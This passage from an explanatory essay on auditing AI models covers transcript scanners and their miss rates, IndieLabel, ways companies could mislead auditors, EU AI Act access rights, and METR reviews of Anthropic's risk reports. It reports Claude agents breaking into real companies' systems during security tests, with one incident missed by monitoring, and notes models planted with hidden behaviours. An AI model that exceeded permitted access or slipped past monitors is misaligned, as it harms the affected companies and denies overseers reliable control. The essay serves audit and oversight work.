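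The benchmark also doesn't measure false accusations. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and nine wrong guesses didn't lower the agent's score if the tenth was right. A company facing ten accusations would want to know how many the auditor would have made against a model with no hidden behaviour. Including some unaltered models in the benchmark would make it possible to measure this.

### Searching what a model has done

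Many audits now concern agents that work through long tasks with software tools. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, the record of a single task can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so nobody can read many such records in full. The article introduces Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce that uses language models to search these records for unexpected behaviour and broken tasks. Docent analyses what the agents wrote and did, so it doesn't need their activations.

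Docent's most useful feature for auditors is the analysis plan, which Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents as a framework for verifiable analysis. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* shows that the interface lists every step with its inputs, prompts and outputs. In one step, a language model might answer the same question about each transcript separately, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A later step groups the answers. A second auditor can see the exact wording of the question, change it and check whether the result still holds. Feature pages and attribution graphs would benefit from a similar record of steps. However, Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* describes a product for teams that build and evaluate agents, so it is not evidence that lay people could carry out such an audit.

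A language model can give wrong answers even when the record is complete. The UK's AI Security Institute advises people who build transcript scanners to check a subset of the results against answers known to be correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a real problem, and a scanner finds 90 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 90 transcripts correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 15 per cent of its flags are correct. The auditor can estimate that share by reading some of the flagged transcripts.

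Misses are harder to measure because the auditor has to read transcripts that the scanner passed. If the auditor reads 300 of these, chosen at random, and finds no problems, the true rate among all the passed transcripts could still be as high as about 1 per cent. With 9,415 passed transcripts, that means up to about 94 missed problems, although in this example there are only 10. The auditor can't make this estimate if the interface shows only the alarms.

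Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during security tests illustrates the difficulty. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic discovered them only while collecting material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

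Finding known cases again is a sensible check, but four cases are too few to establish a low miss rate. A scan that misses three incidents in ten would still find all four about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). All four came from tests built by the same partner, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble an incident nobody has found. The use of Claude to review Claude's behaviour is another reason for an outsider to check a sample.

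### Audits by the people a model affects

The users in these examples were researchers, engineers or AI agents. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes IndieLabel, one of the few auditing tools tested on people without technical training. People use it to audit models that score how toxic online comments are. The user rates a small number of comments, and the software predicts how they would rate thousands of others by comparing their ratings with those of the people who labelled the model's training data. It then shows the topics on which the user and the model seem to disagree most, and helps the user write a report with examples.

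Seventeen non-technical participants used the interface to audit a popular toxicity model. They found problems that formal audits had already reported, as well as some that had received little attention. For example, the model failed to flag veiled hate that reinforces stigma, but flagged slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. Experts outside these groups might never have thought to test for this.

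The ratings IndieLabel uses to reveal a disagreement are predictions and may be wrong, so a user should rate the actual comments before citing them in a report. One person's disagreement with the model also doesn't show that the model is wrong, so a second auditor would need ratings from other people in the same group. Both checks are easy for lay people to understand and carry out. IndieLabel doesn't require them to interpret activations, which may be why 17 people could do useful work with it.

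### When the company chooses what the auditor sees

The company under audit often supplies the model, the examples and the display. It can send the auditor a different model from the one customers use, or show only transcripts in which a safeguard worked. Even an honest company will tend to build displays that answer only the questions it has thought of. The auditor must therefore be able to use the display to argue against the people who made it, which is also Victor's test for interactive articles.

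Developers can also manipulate explanations to look benign. Casper and colleagues cite research in which explanation methods gave misleading accounts of harmful decisions, and Geirhos and colleagues produced misleading synthesised pictures of what image units respond to. An audit has to convince even people who suspect companies of doing this, whether or not any do.

Some safeguards take little effort. The developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the model's files before the auditor chooses any inputs, so it can't later change them to suit the test. The auditor can then pick inputs at random from a large collection and add some of their own. Sending the same requests to the audit copy and the public product would reveal many differences between them, but could miss those that appear only on rare inputs.

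The auditor should also be able to export the raw activations and recalculate some of the displayed numbers with independent software. This would expose a display that draws the data wrongly or leaves out inconvenient results. Recalculating would not help if someone had altered the model itself so that even a correct calculation gives a harmless-looking explanation, which is why the auditor also needs to test the model's behaviour. A third party could also plant a known fault in a copy of the model. If the company's display looks just as reassuring with the fault as without it, the display is not evidence that the original model is free of that fault.

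An auditor's independence also depends on their financial ties to the company and on the company's permission. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and announces that METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. That is much more access than most outside auditors get, but Anthropic offered it voluntarily.

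### What EU law provides

The EU's AI Act (2024) gives different rights to the organisations that use a system, the people it affects and the authorities that supervise it. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. For software that ranks job applicants, which counts as high-risk, the deployer could be an employer. The Act doesn't prescribe a type of explanation, so a provider could meet this duty with clear instructions and no view of the model's internals. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so the date each duty applies needs checking.

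Article 86 lets people ask the deployer of most kinds of high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that relied on the system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A rejected applicant could use this right to learn that a low score from the ranking model decided the outcome. The article does not entitle the applicant to the model's activations, or to a comparison with other applicants that might show discrimination.

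Public authorities have stronger powers. Under Article 74, national market surveillance authorities can obtain the documentation and training data of a high-risk system, and its source code if other ways of checking it have proved insufficient. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the information it has requested is not enough. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

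These powers would let official auditors get the deeper access that Casper and colleagues recommend. They don't cover journalists, charities or private auditors, who must rely on outputs, open models or the company's consent.

### What METR read and the public could not

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an auditor's conclusion can depend on access. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this claim for METR, using the internal version of the report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

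They thought Anthropic was probably right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less faith in the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Someone with only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about risk while trusting the monitoring too much, which would matter as soon as a more capable model arrived.

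Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues report that its comments led to small changes in wording and method but none in their conclusions. They had seen only the internal report, but METR's access has varied between reviews. For a pilot review in 2025, METR also received written answers and interviewed key employees. For a review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) received passages that the public could not read. Reviews by the same organisation can rest on very different evidence, which is why Casper and colleagues want every audit to state what access the auditors had.

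Giving an auditor deeper access does not guarantee that the public will see more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Interfaces for auditors could similarly label the places where a company has withheld a result, so that readers don't assume they are seeing every result.

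The gap between a report's public and private versions can matter even when the figures barely differ. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two versions. The public one said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.
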